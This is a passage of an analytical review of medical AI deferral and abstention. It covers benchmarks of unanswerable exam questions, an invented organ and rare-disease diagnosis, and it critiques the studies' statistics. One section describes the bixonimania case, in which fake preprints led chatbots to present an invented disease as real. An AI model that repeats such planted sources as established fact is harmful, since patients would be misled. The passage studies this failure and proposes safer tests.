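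Lechuga López and colleagues tried such up-weighting on the three combined models. MedFuse's average selective AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.764. Its selective AUROC rose for the 17 least frequent conditions (from 0.560 to 0.872 for stroke) and fell for the eight most frequent (from 0.872 to 0.826 for respiratory failure).

With up-weighting, deferral no longer harmed the other two models' performance, but it did not improve it either. DrFuse averaged a selective AUROC of 0.721 and an ordinary AUROC of 0.720, and MeTra averaged 0.699 on both. The researchers describe the gains across models as small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant. The margins of error for single conditions were often around 0.1, larger than many of the changes.

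Up-weighting also distorts the probabilities. MedFuse's calibration error fell from 49 to 8 points for patients with the condition but rose from 2 to 5 points overall. A hospital would have to convert the inflated probabilities back before applying Chow's rule.

The study covers one hospital, and its test patients came from the same source as its training patients, so it gives no evidence about a disease with five training cases or none. But if deferral can go wrong for pneumonia, which had almost 1,500 training cases, we can't assume it works for diseases with far fewer.

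### Learned deferral and uncertainty estimates

A network might learn a better rule for deferring than a fixed formula like entropy. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) combined the two approaches in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. They trained 50 copies of a diagnostic network from different random starting points. A second, small network received the 50 predictions and two measures of uncertainty, then either gave a diagnosis or deferred.

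They compared this with an ordinary learned-deferral network, adjusting both to reach the same F1 score on the cases each did not defer. F1 normally combines the share of actual positives a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Task | F1 of both methods | Deferred, ordinary method | Deferred, with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from discharge notes | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
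| Any accompanying illness, from insurance and hospital data | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Fluid around the lung, from X-rays | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung, from X-rays | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

Deferring whenever the 50 networks disagreed was less dependable. For heart attacks, it worked about as well as the new method. But on both X-ray tasks, all 50 networks gave the same diagnosis for every patient, so this approach never deferred, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

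The two methods had the same reported F1 score, 0.84, but were not equally safe. Among the collapsed-lung cases that it kept, the ordinary method had a reported sensitivity of 42%, against 85% for the new one. With a sensitivity of 42%, the usual F1 could be at most 0.59, so 0.84 cannot be the F1 for finding the disease. The numbers fit an F1 for recognising patients *without* a collapsed lung, unless the paper has swapped sensitivity and specificity.

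The study also provides little evidence about rare diseases. All the target conditions were in the training data, and Liu and colleagues balanced the groups by removing most of the patients without the target condition. In the heart-attack data, this raised the share of notes from patients with a heart attack from 11% to 45%.

One deferral method did worse when the disease was uncommon. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* tested it on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The study compared two learned-deferral methods with five ways of estimating uncertainty. The training data included images of glaucoma, and the researchers trained the uncertainty-based networks on extra copies of them.

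The table gives the results for six of the seven methods. The last column shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on glaucoma and on healthy eyes, for the images that remained.

| Method | AUROC | Glaucoma recognised without deferral | Effect of deferring more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.810 | 53% | Improved |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 71% | Improved |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 39% | Improved |
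| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 65% | Worsened |
| One-stage learned deferral | 0.836 | 64% | Improved, then worsened |
| Two-stage learned deferral (Liu and colleagues) | 0.818 | 44% | Improved, then worsened |

SWAG, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout each have their own way of producing ten slightly different versions of a network. They run an image through all ten and measure how much the answers vary. The remaining method, an ensemble of ten separately trained networks, had the highest AUROC (0.852) but recognised only 49% of the glaucoma cases.

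The two-stage method was in effect detecting glaucoma a second time instead of predicting its own errors. It mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Sending glaucoma patients to a doctor is not a serious problem in a screening programme, though balanced accuracy on the remaining images does not measure any benefit from doing so.

Learned deferral was also hard to adjust. The researchers trained ten models per method with different penalties for deferring, and slight changes in the penalty produced large jumps in the share of images deferred. The uncertainty methods need no retraining, since a hospital can just move the threshold, but they had a milder version of the same problem. Most of their uncertainty values were close to zero, so a small change in the threshold could defer every image.

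On blurred images, most methods behaved much as before. On noisy ones, only SWAG and the Bayesian network kept improving as they deferred more, and the two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate. None of the models could acceptably classify photographs from a camera that was not in the training data, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. This omission is unfortunate because a model should defer when it fails on images from a new camera.

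These results favour uncertainty estimates, and SWAG in particular, but they come from one dataset and one disease. Both learned methods also used a fixed penalty for deferring and had no record of which images human experts got right, so they could not learn where a doctor would do better, which is the main advantage of learned deferral.

### Choosing between the AI and the clinic

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) describes Google's CoDoC system, which uses clinicians' results to learn when to accept an existing AI's reading and when to rely on the clinic's normal procedure. It finds a range of AI confidence scores within which the clinic should decide.

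The researchers tested CoDoC on screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. In British breast screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical, so these are estimates of what the system would have achieved in clinical use.

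Neither cancer nor tuberculosis was new to the system. CoDoC's rule depends on the AI's score, so it treats patients with the same score alike. If an unusual tumour gets the same score as healthy tissue, CoDoC cannot tell the two apart.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the same idea to scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. As with CoDoC, this reduction comes from knowing whether the radiologist or the model is better at each familiar condition.

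### Detecting that the evidence is missing

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained language models to detect when a patient's record lacks the evidence to confirm a diagnosis. Their system, ConfiDx, reads a hospital note, names the most likely disease and explains the choice. It also indicates whether the note contains enough evidence for a confident diagnosis and, if not, explains what is missing.

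Zhou and colleagues defined "enough evidence" using published diagnostic criteria for 18 heart, liver and hormonal diseases. Software marked the evidence in each note that matched the criteria. The researchers then hid some of this evidence to make incomplete versions, and medical experts checked that this had not changed the diagnosis. Half of the notes were incomplete. The researchers trained four open models, each with 70 billion parameters, on 17,057 notes covering 12 of the diseases.

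Before this training, the best model scored 0.057 at recognising incomplete notes. Afterwards, the four models scored between 0.594 and 0.658. On notes from a Minnesota hospital, the average was 0.497. The score appears to be the share of incomplete notes that a model flagged, since random guessing would give an ordinary accuracy of about 0.5, far above 0.057.

Zhou and colleagues left the other six diseases out of training. On 409 notes about these diseases, the models named the right disease only 26% to 29% of the time. Their average score for recognising incomplete notes was 0.471, compared with 0.046 without the training. The researchers call this "fair robustness".

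The F1 scores suggest a less favourable reading. If the recognition score is the share of incomplete notes flagged, an average F1 of 0.497 implies that only about 53% of the flagged notes were incomplete. Half of all the notes were incomplete, so random flagging would have been right almost as often. For the 12 diseases used in training, the same calculation gives 70% to 77%. ConfiDx may have learned to flag notes more often without learning to judge the evidence for an unfamiliar disease.

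The six diseases were absent only from this additional training. They are established diseases with published criteria, and the underlying models had almost certainly already been trained on text about them. A disease unknown to medicine would be harder still, because it has no criteria. Patients with it may even meet the criteria for another disease, as patients with VEXAS syndrome often did for relapsing polychondritis. A system that checked only whether those criteria were met would have classified the evidence as complete.

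Zhou and colleagues also tested five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 20 published case reports. The models were given the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and only had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. The commercial models averaged 52%, while the ConfiDx models scored 80% to 90%. Each of the 20 reports counts for five percentage points, and much stronger commercial models have appeared since.

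Real notes are also incomplete less often than the test notes. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which 13.6% of primary-care visits had missing clinical information. At that rate, if this reading of the figures is right, only about a third of the best model's flags would be correct, even for the diseases it trained on. Such flags could still be useful if the missing item is a cheap blood test, but less so if it is a biopsy. The models' explanations should tell the doctor which test to order, but the models explained the uncertainty correctly in only 21% to 25% of cases.

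In a sample of 200 notes about the six withheld diseases, human experts did better than ConfiDx alone on all four tasks and named the right disease in 162 notes. For these patients, at least, handing the case to an expert would have been worthwhile.

### What an adequate report would contain

A single average would have hidden most of the failures in these studies. A useful report would give risk and coverage for each condition, calculating risk among patients who *have* the condition. It would also hold the workload constant, because any system can catch more rare diseases by deferring more patients.

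For each condition, the report could then divide the patients into those the system diagnosed correctly, those it deferred and those it missed. The table does this for the 80 invented stroke patients, assuming that doctors can review 50 of the 1,000 cases. The last row is for a hypothetical better detector that picks out 15 of the 35 hidden strokes.

| Deferral rule | Strokes recognised | Strokes deferred | Strokes missed | False alarms |
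|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 45 | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| Lowest confidence first | 0 | 45 | 35 | 0 |
| 50 patients at random | 43 | 4 | 33 | 5 |
| Better detector | 45 | 15 | 20 | 5 |

The confidence rule misses as many strokes as a system that never defers, and slightly more than one that defers at random, even though it defers 56% of the strokes while sending only 5% of the patients to doctors. The deferral rate for a rare condition is therefore informative only alongside the number of cases missed. Comparing a system with random deferral shows whether it used the doctors' time well.

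The report should also state how many training and test cases each condition had, and whether any condition was absent from training. If a condition had 10 test cases and no misses, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

Most rare diseases will have fewer than 10 test cases, so researchers will have to pool cases from different diseases. They should group the diseases by how much harm a confident error would do, and choose the groups before seeing the results. The Google dermatology study did something similar for its most dangerous rare conditions. Pooling by organ or by frequency alone could put a harmless discolouration in the same group as a lymphoma.

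## Language models given unanswerable questions and invented diseases

Unlike a closed-set classifier, whose arithmetic makes it choose among 26 skin conditions, a language model has no fixed list of diseases. It writes its answer piece by piece, so it can name any disease in its training text, describe an illness that has no name, or report that it cannot explain the symptoms. A language model that diagnoses eczema in a patient whose illness it cannot identify could therefore have answered differently.

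Language models are also harder to test. To withhold a disease, researchers would have to remove it from the training data, but companies rarely disclose what those data contain. Even a disease with a single published case report may be included. Researchers have mostly changed the questions instead.

Suppose an exam question describes the woman in Brussels, includes her biopsy result and offers four diagnoses. A researcher could replace the correct diagnosis, "mycosis fungoides", with "none of the above". They could delete the biopsy result, which leaves too little evidence to decide. Or they could ask about a disease that does not exist.

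### Exam questions with no right answer

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a test of this kind that extends a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes MetaMedQA, the test has 1,373 questions with six options each: four ordinary answers, "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer".

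*Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that an ordinary answer is correct for 1,096 of the questions, "None of the above" for 115, and "I don't know" for 162. The last group includes 100 questions about a fictional organ. Missing-answer recall is the share of the 115 for which a model picks "None of the above", and unknown recall is the share of the 162 for which it picks "I don't know".

Griot and colleagues tested twelve models and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The models gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent. With the basic prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified only six of the 162 unanswerable questions, an unknown recall of 3.7%. With prompts warning that some questions might be unanswerable, its recall rose to between 44% and 52%.

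Newer models do much better in some respects. In May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* tested two more OpenAI models on all 1,373 questions. GPT-5.5 answered 84.9% correctly, against 56.4% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. In September, *Jev in Medicine* tested a model called Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The table gives the results by type of question. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1-nano, accuracy on answerable questions is estimated from overall accuracy and the two recall figures.

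| Model | Answerable questions right | Missing-answer recall | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 65% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 91% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Jev | 86.5% | 53.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 94.6% | 73.9% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol had the best results in the first two columns and the worst in the third, where GPT-4.1-nano did three times as well. The prompts probably explain most of the gap, since it seems unlikely that the newer model is so much worse at recognising an unanswerable question. In the May study, the models had to state with every answer whether they needed more information, which hints that information may be missing. Nobody had told Jev or GPT-6 Sol that a question might be unanswerable. GPT-4o improved after a warning, which also suggests that the prompt affects the results, but no one appears to have published results for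 GPT-6 Sol with that warning.

Low unknown recall without a warning is therefore better evidence of what a model does by default than of what it could do. The default still matters because a patient who types symptoms into a chatbot will not add a warning. A hospital that builds its own software can add one, but would also need to know how often the warning makes the model give up on questions it could have answered. Without a warning, Jev picked "I don't know" only 18 times, and 17 of those answers were correct. A model given a warning would presumably pick it more often, with a smaller share of those answers being correct.

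Jev's mistakes also depended on the kind of unanswerable question. On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, it chose an ordinary answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 62 other unanswerable questions, and Jev chose an ordinary answer to 52 of them. It seems to have been more likely to avoid an ordinary answer when the organ was strange than when the topic was familiar but something was missing. This is a bad sign for patients with unrecognised diseases, whose symptoms usually look familiar.

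The scoring is strict in counting "none of the above" as an error on the fictional-organ questions, since a doctor who saw that response would at least know that the model had rejected every diagnosis offered. If that response also counted as abstaining, Jev's abstention rate on these questions would rise from 10% to 48%.

A single accuracy figure doesn't separate how well a model answers medical questions from how well it recognizes unanswerable ones. *Medmarks* scores MetaMedQA by overall accuracy, and a model that never picked "I don't know" could still get 88%. GPT-6 Sol gets about 83%, slightly less than GPT-5.5, even though GPT-6 Sol is better at the medical questions that have answers.

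### Confidence in the wrong answers

The models' stated confidence would have helped a doctor catch errors more with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-4.1-nano. In the May study, GPT-5.5's average confidence was 91.2%, about six points above its accuracy, while GPT-4.1-nano's was 23 points above. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 82% of the time for GPT-5.5, but 58% of the time for GPT-4.1-nano, which is not much better than chance.

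That is a large improvement, but GPT-5.5's wrong answers still had high confidence on average. The abstract of *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* does not give this average, but the published statistics imply that it was between about 58% and 84%. Average confidence across all answers was 0.912, accuracy was 0.849, and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.112. The true value is probably in the upper part of the range, because the lowest value would require every confidence to be either 0% or 100%. Many of GPT-5.5's wrong answers could therefore pass the 80% threshold in the earlier example of Chow's rule.

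### Taking away the deciding fact

MetaMedQA mixes several kinds of unanswerable question. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, separated two changes that could make a model abstain, which were removing a fact and offering a way out. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, starts from 1,007 licensing-exam questions and 1,000 from a commercial question bank called AMBOSS. Each question has four variants:

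| | No abstention option | Abstention option added |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question | Original | Abstention |
| Key fact removed | Perturbed | Abstention and perturbed |

To make the perturbed variants, GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one whose absence would most hinder a correct answer, and rewrote the question without it.

The researchers measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. They scored each option in two ways, by one minus its probability and by the total probability of all options at least as likely. If three options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the 30% option scores 0.7 by the first method and 0.9 by the second.

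Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstention option raises uncertainty and abstention far more than removing a fact does. For abstention, this follows almost from the design, since a model cannot choose an option that isn't there. The finding is still useful to people who build diagnostic software, because a model given a form with boxes only for diagnoses will fill in a diagnosis.

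The claim about uncertainty is weaker because an extra option also allows larger sets. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a typical case, the average set on the licensing-exam questions had 2.06 of the five options at first, 2.50 of six after the researchers added an abstention option, and 2.71 of five when they removed a fact instead. Those are 41%, 42% and 54% of the available options, so the share barely changed with the added option but rose considerably when the fact was removed. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern, while for Qwen2.5 7B the two changes had about the same effect.

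Comparing the two variants with an abstention option is more informative. A model that can detect missing evidence should abstain much more often when the key fact is removed. The next table gives the abstention rates for seven open models on the licensing-exam questions, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact removed |
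|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 53% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | 8% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26% | 41% | 39% |

The two most accurate models almost never abstained. Qwen3 0.6B abstained on two questions in five whether or not a fact was missing, so its high rate was not a response to missing evidence. Qwen2.5 7B abstained more often when a fact was missing, but it also abstained on 38% of complete questions, which lowered its share of correct answers on those questions from 54% to 38%. In a hospital, these needless abstentions would lead to unnecessary referrals.

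The tables also list abstention rates of exactly zero for four GPT models, even for the variants with no abstention option, where most of the open models have a dash. Some of the GPT accuracies are identical for complete and incomplete questions. The zeros may be placeholders or the result of a processing error, so they are weak evidence that these models never abstain.

The prompt also discouraged abstention. It described exactly one option as correct and included the instruction, "Please make your best effort and select the correct answer." Those instructions would probably lead a person taking an exam to guess too.

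Four worked examples seem to help some of the models. Qwen3 8B's abstention rate on incomplete questions rose from 13% to 29%, while its rate on complete questions fell slightly. However, the examples for incomplete questions came from a pool in which abstaining was sometimes the right answer, and none of the examples for complete questions showed abstaining as the right answer. The model could have been copying the examples without detecting that information was missing.

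Removing a fact does not always make a question unanswerable. Human annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. In the answers compared with these judgments, Qwen abstained on five of the 38, a recall of 13%, and on two of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should. The second claim is well supported, but five of the seven abstentions were appropriate (71%), and abstaining on questions at random would have been appropriate 78% of the time. The sample is too small to show that the model was worse than random, but there is no sign that it abstained more often on the questions where it should have.

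A stronger model with clearer instructions did far better. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026) altered 100 exam questions in two ways. One version replaced the right answer with a statement that no other answer was correct, and the other removed context and added a statement that there was not enough information. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of the original questions correctly, 82 of the first version and 80 of the second.

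In this test, only the altered questions included a hint that one option indicated a missing answer or missing information. A model that always picked that option would have scored 100%. Even with the hint, Opus 4.8 gave a definite wrong answer to about one altered question in five. The test did not measure how often the model would abstain unnecessarily if complete questions included the same hint.

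### How the way out is worded

How often a model abstains also depends on how the abstention option is worded. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on two sets of exam questions and a set of difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They first gave each model the right answer and one wrong one, then added wrong answers until there were three. Next they replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

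When every answer offered was wrong, all 17 models abstained less often than they had picked the right answer when it was available. On the journal cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 picked "None of the Above" about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%. GPT-5.2 picked the option about 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Random choice among the four options would pick each one 25% of the time.

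Some of the difference between the wordings is reasonable. A model that identifies the patient's disease and finds it isn't listed can truthfully pick "None of the Above", while "I don't know" would be false. But when "I need assistance" is offered instead, the only alternative is a diagnosis the model should be able to recognise as wrong. "I need assistance" is the closest of the three to deferral, and the models used it least. Even when the only other option was a single wrong diagnosis, they asked for assistance just 36% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random choice.

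A developer who gives a model the option to defer has to test the exact wording with the exact model. Many developers would probably assume it makes no difference whether they label the option "I don't know" or "refer to a specialist." But Guo and colleagues found that adding "I don't know" to the options can increase the share of wrong answers.

As the number of wrong answer options grew from one to three, GPT-5.2's abstention rate on the journal cases fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy. More plausible diagnoses apparently give the model more chances to find one it will accept. If the same holds outside exams, software that lists ten candidate diagnoses and then asks the model to choose could make deferral less likely than software that asks an open question.

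Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention the "humility deficit" and report that it grows with model size. The deficit can grow even when larger models abstain more often, because it grows whenever accuracy rises faster than abstention. Suppose a small model has 30% accuracy and a 20% abstention rate, and a large one has 80% and 50%. The deficit triples from 10 points to 30, but the large model rejects wrong answers more than twice as often. GPT-5.2 abstained more often than GPT-4o.

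### Models that check other answers

A hospital might have a second model check the first one's diagnosis, but the checker would then have to recognise the cases it cannot judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested this ability. Five models each wrote short answers to the 3,800 German medical questions in the MedQADE set, which have no options to choose from. Ten physicians and nine models then rated the 19,000 answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide.

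The best model rater, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians agreed with the consensus of the others. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.694, while the physicians averaged 0.709. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Physicians abstained more often on questions they considered harder, whereas seven of the nine models abstained in no more than 0.51% of their ratings (fewer than 100 of the 19,000). Two of the strongest raters never abstained.

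This does not necessarily mean that the models rated badly. A model that agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other may have less reason to abstain than a neurologist asked about skin disease. The researchers also set the models to their lowest reasoning level, and most of the models were small or fast versions. But no rater is equally reliable on every question, and one that never abstains doesn't show which of its ratings to doubt. Four of the five models that rated their own answers also rated them more favorably than models from other families did. A second model, particularly one from the same company, is therefore a poor substitute for a specialist when the first is given something unfamiliar.

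### An organ that does not exist

The tests so far use real medicine, so a model may know the disease even when the researchers hide the answer. An invented disease removes that possibility. In *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2024) invented a gland called the Glianorex, which sits in the chest and regulates emotions. They had GPT-4 write a textbook about its anatomy, hormones and diseases, and then write 264 multiple-choice questions from it. Each question had four options, so a test-taker who knew nothing about the gland should have scored about 25%, but the models averaged about 67%.

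In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues extended the test with a second textbook and 224 questions by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average score fell slightly to 64%. Two physicians each answered 100 of the questions, and both scored 27%. They said they had to guess because the questions relied on made-up terms.

To find out how a model could do so well on a subject that does not exist, the researchers studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model that scored 70%. When they deleted the questions and showed it only the four options, it still scored 46.5%, so the options alone gave away a good part of the answer. The model's written reasoning included the exam tactic of preferring a highly specific answer when the others were generic. It also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones. Sometimes it made things up, and in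 one case it described an imaginary scan of the gland as the best test for an imaginary inflammation. It did not favor longer answers, so length was not the clue.

The models may have had an advantage over the physicians because language models wrote the questions, and another language model might recognise how they tend to phrase a correct option. Using two different language models to write the questions only partly reduces this concern. The comparison with two physicians shows only that the models are better at this kind of guessing, not that they have better medical judgment.

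The result shows that a model can get a high multiple-choice score without any knowledge of the disease in question. A score of 64% on four-option questions about rare diseases is therefore no evidence that a model knows anything about them. Models that did better on the real licensing exam also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, which suggests that the real exam partly measures skill at taking exams. The result is not evidence of overconfidence, because the models had to choose one of four answers and could not object that the gland does not exist, so guessing was their best option.

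MetaMedQA later added the missing option to decline to answer, but Jev still chose an ordinary answer to 52 of the benchmark's 100 questions about the Glianorex, a fictional organ. By then, the Glianorex had been in published papers for two years. A recent model may have learned from them that the organ is fictional, or may even have seen the questions and answers. Either would make the result hard to interpret, so researchers need to invent a new organ for each generation of models.

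A question about an invented disease such as "Glianorex degeneration" also contains an unknown word that should make any doctor suspicious, whereas a case of a novel disease may not. The symptoms of VEXAS syndrome, for example, all have familiar names, so a model that had learned to reject unknown words could still mistake it for relapsing polychondritis. Passing an invented-disease test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would handle a novel disease than failing one.

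Missing-option questions have a similar limitation. The model can work out the right diagnosis and then check whether it is among the options. When the disease is unknown to the model, it cannot work out the diagnosis and must instead detect that even its best explanation fits the patient poorly, which is a different and probably harder task.

### A disease with planted sources

In the Glianorex test, the models had only the question to go on, whereas the bixonimania experiment gave them false sources. In 2024, fake preprints (papers posted online before peer review) described bixonimania, a condition invented for the experiment. Chatbots then presented it to users as real.

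The Glianorex and bixonimania failures have different causes and remedies. A model that answers questions about the Glianorex is guessing without knowledge, while a chatbot that describes bixonimania may be accurately repeating a source it should not have trusted. A novelty score would not help much with bixonimania, because the name and symptoms match documents in the training data or the search results, and the chatbot's confidence might be high for the same reason. Web search can help with a disease described after the training cutoff, but it could make this failure more likely by finding the planted papers.

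A simple rule against trusting preprints could also exclude reports of real new diseases, because the first report of any new disease is a single source that nobody has confirmed. The table compares the two invented conditions with a real one.

| | No published description | One or two first reports |
|---|---|---|
| Real disease | VEXAS syndrome in 2019 | VEXAS syndrome when first described in 2020 |
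| Invented disease | Glianorex degeneration before the 2024 preprint | Bixonimania |

In the left-hand column, a model has no information about either disease and should say so if a user asks about one by name.

The right-hand column is harder because texts about real and invented diseases can look alike. A forger can write that 25 patients had the same mutation as easily as a geneticist can report it. If the disease is real, other laboratories can look for the mutation in their own patients and find it. A chatbot cannot do that test, but it can report that the condition appears in only one or two papers, who wrote them, whether they have passed peer review and whether any independent group has confirmed them. Several web pages that repeat the same preprint should count as one source. For a patient who seems to match the description, the next step is referral to a clinician who can check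 for other causes and contact researchers who study the condition, which is useful whether or not the disease turns out to be real.

Bixonimania is a striking demonstration, but it does not give a failure rate. It covers one invented condition and chatbots from 2024 onwards. Now that people have written about the hoax, a chatbot that calls bixonimania fake may only be repeating that coverage. Planting false papers on the public web also risks misleading patients and other researchers.

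A better experiment would keep the false papers in a private search index that only the tested models can use. Researchers could invent dozens of diseases and vary the number of papers, the journals and the amount of apparent confirmation. They would mix in real diseases described after the models' training cutoffs, with the same amount of published support, so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by rejecting every new disease. Then they could measure how often a model presents an invented disease as established and how often it dismisses a real one.

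## Language models on real rare-disease cases

A diagnostic system has less reason to defer if it can recognise the patient's disease, so the right amount of deferral depends partly on how well current systems recognise rare diseases. The results of two prominent studies seem to conflict on this. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2025, journal version 2026), Reese, Chimirri and colleagues tested seven language models on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. The best model ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases (its Recall@1), while Exomiser, a traditional program with no language model, reached 35.5%. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that DeepRare averaged a Recall@1 of 57.18% from symptoms alone. On 168 hospital cases with genetic data, DeepRare scored 69.1% and Exomiser 55.9%.

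### What the systems had to work with

Exomiser uses the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for signs, symptoms and test findings. It compares a patient's HPO terms with the profiles of known genetic diseases and ranks the diseases by how well they match. If a laboratory has sequenced the patient's genes, Exomiser can also use the variants. Many diagnostic laboratories and Britain's Genomic Medicine Service use it.

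Reese and colleagues gave no genetic data to either Exomiser or the language models. Each patient had one of 378 diseases, and the average patient had 16 HPO terms. Exomiser received the terms, and the language models received a short text that listed them along with the patient's age and sex. The language models had no search engine or other tools. The best language model was OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. Exomiser's lead over it was larger when more of the ranked diagnoses were counted. Exomiser had the correct disease in its top ten 58.5% of the time, against 36.8% for o1-preview.

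Software scored the answers by matching them to a standard catalogue of diseases. It accepted a disease's general name when the correct answer was a specific genetic subtype, because symptoms often don't distinguish the subtypes. Some of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, but automatic scoring left little room for favouritism. Human graders are less consistent; in an earlier study that Reese and colleagues cite, two graders agreed on only 66% of their scores for 80 difficult cases.

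In the 168-case comparison, DeepRare and Exomiser both had each patient's HPO terms and exome (the protein-coding part of the genome). DeepRare also had more than 40 tools and databases, including Exomiser.

### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

DeepRare is built around a language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default. It first converts the doctor's description into HPO terms. Next it searches the web for relevant documents and a database for similar patients, runs older diagnostic programs on the terms, and stores the results in a shared memory. The language model uses these results to draft a list of candidate diseases. If there is an exome, other tools annotate its variants, often thousands, and rank them by likely importance. The language model then revises its list.

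To check the draft, DeepRare converts each candidate to a standard disease name, searches for more information about that disease, and has the language model judge again whether the patient fits. If no candidate passes, the system returns to the earlier steps and collects more evidence until one does. The final output is a ranked list of diseases, with reasoning and references for each.

When DeepRare's check rejects every candidate diagnosis, the system searches again, although this would be a natural point to defer. More searching would not have helped a patient with VEXAS syndrome in 2019, before the syndrome was described, and DeepRare might well have returned a diagnosis of relapsing polychondritis. A better design for such patients would stop after a few failed rounds and report which findings no candidate explained.

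A doctor cannot tell from DeepRare's references which of its diagnoses to doubt. Specialists reviewed 180 of its cases and judged 95.4% of the references reliable and relevant to the diagnosis given. Far more than 4.6% of the diagnoses were wrong, so many wrong diagnoses must have come with sound references.

Zhao and colleagues also had specialists classify 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. In 41% of them, DeepRare had given too much weight to vague findings and too little to distinctive ones. In another 38.5%, it had found the right type of disease but confused the patient's condition with a close mimic that has a different genetic cause. HPO terms alone could not distinguish the two diseases, so these patients needed a genetic test.

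### How far the results conflict

The two studies report similar results for language models without tools. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone had a Recall@1 of 26.1% on five public data sets, close to the 23.6% that Reese and colleagues report for o1-preview on other cases. GPT-4o reached 54.7% when used as the central model in DeepRare. Most of DeepRare's advantage therefore comes from its tools and repeated checks, not from an unusually knowledgeable model.

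The comparison with Exomiser is also limited. DeepRare includes Exomiser, so its lead of 22 patients on the 168 cases shows that Exomiser works better when combined with a language model and other tools, but not that a language model can replace it. On another 162 cases, from a children's hospital in Hunan, DeepRare led by 63.6% to 58.0%, a difference of nine patients that could be due to chance. For the tasks with symptoms alone, Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with two other traditional tools instead of Exomiser.

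Studies conflict on whether Exomiser beats a plain language model at diagnosis from symptoms, and the result seems to depend on the cases and the model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, tested both on 1,197 cases from RareBench, a 2024 collection that also supplied some of DeepRare's test cases. GPT-5 had a Recall@1 of 35.3% and Exomiser had 23.2%, whereas Reese and colleagues found that Exomiser beat older language models.

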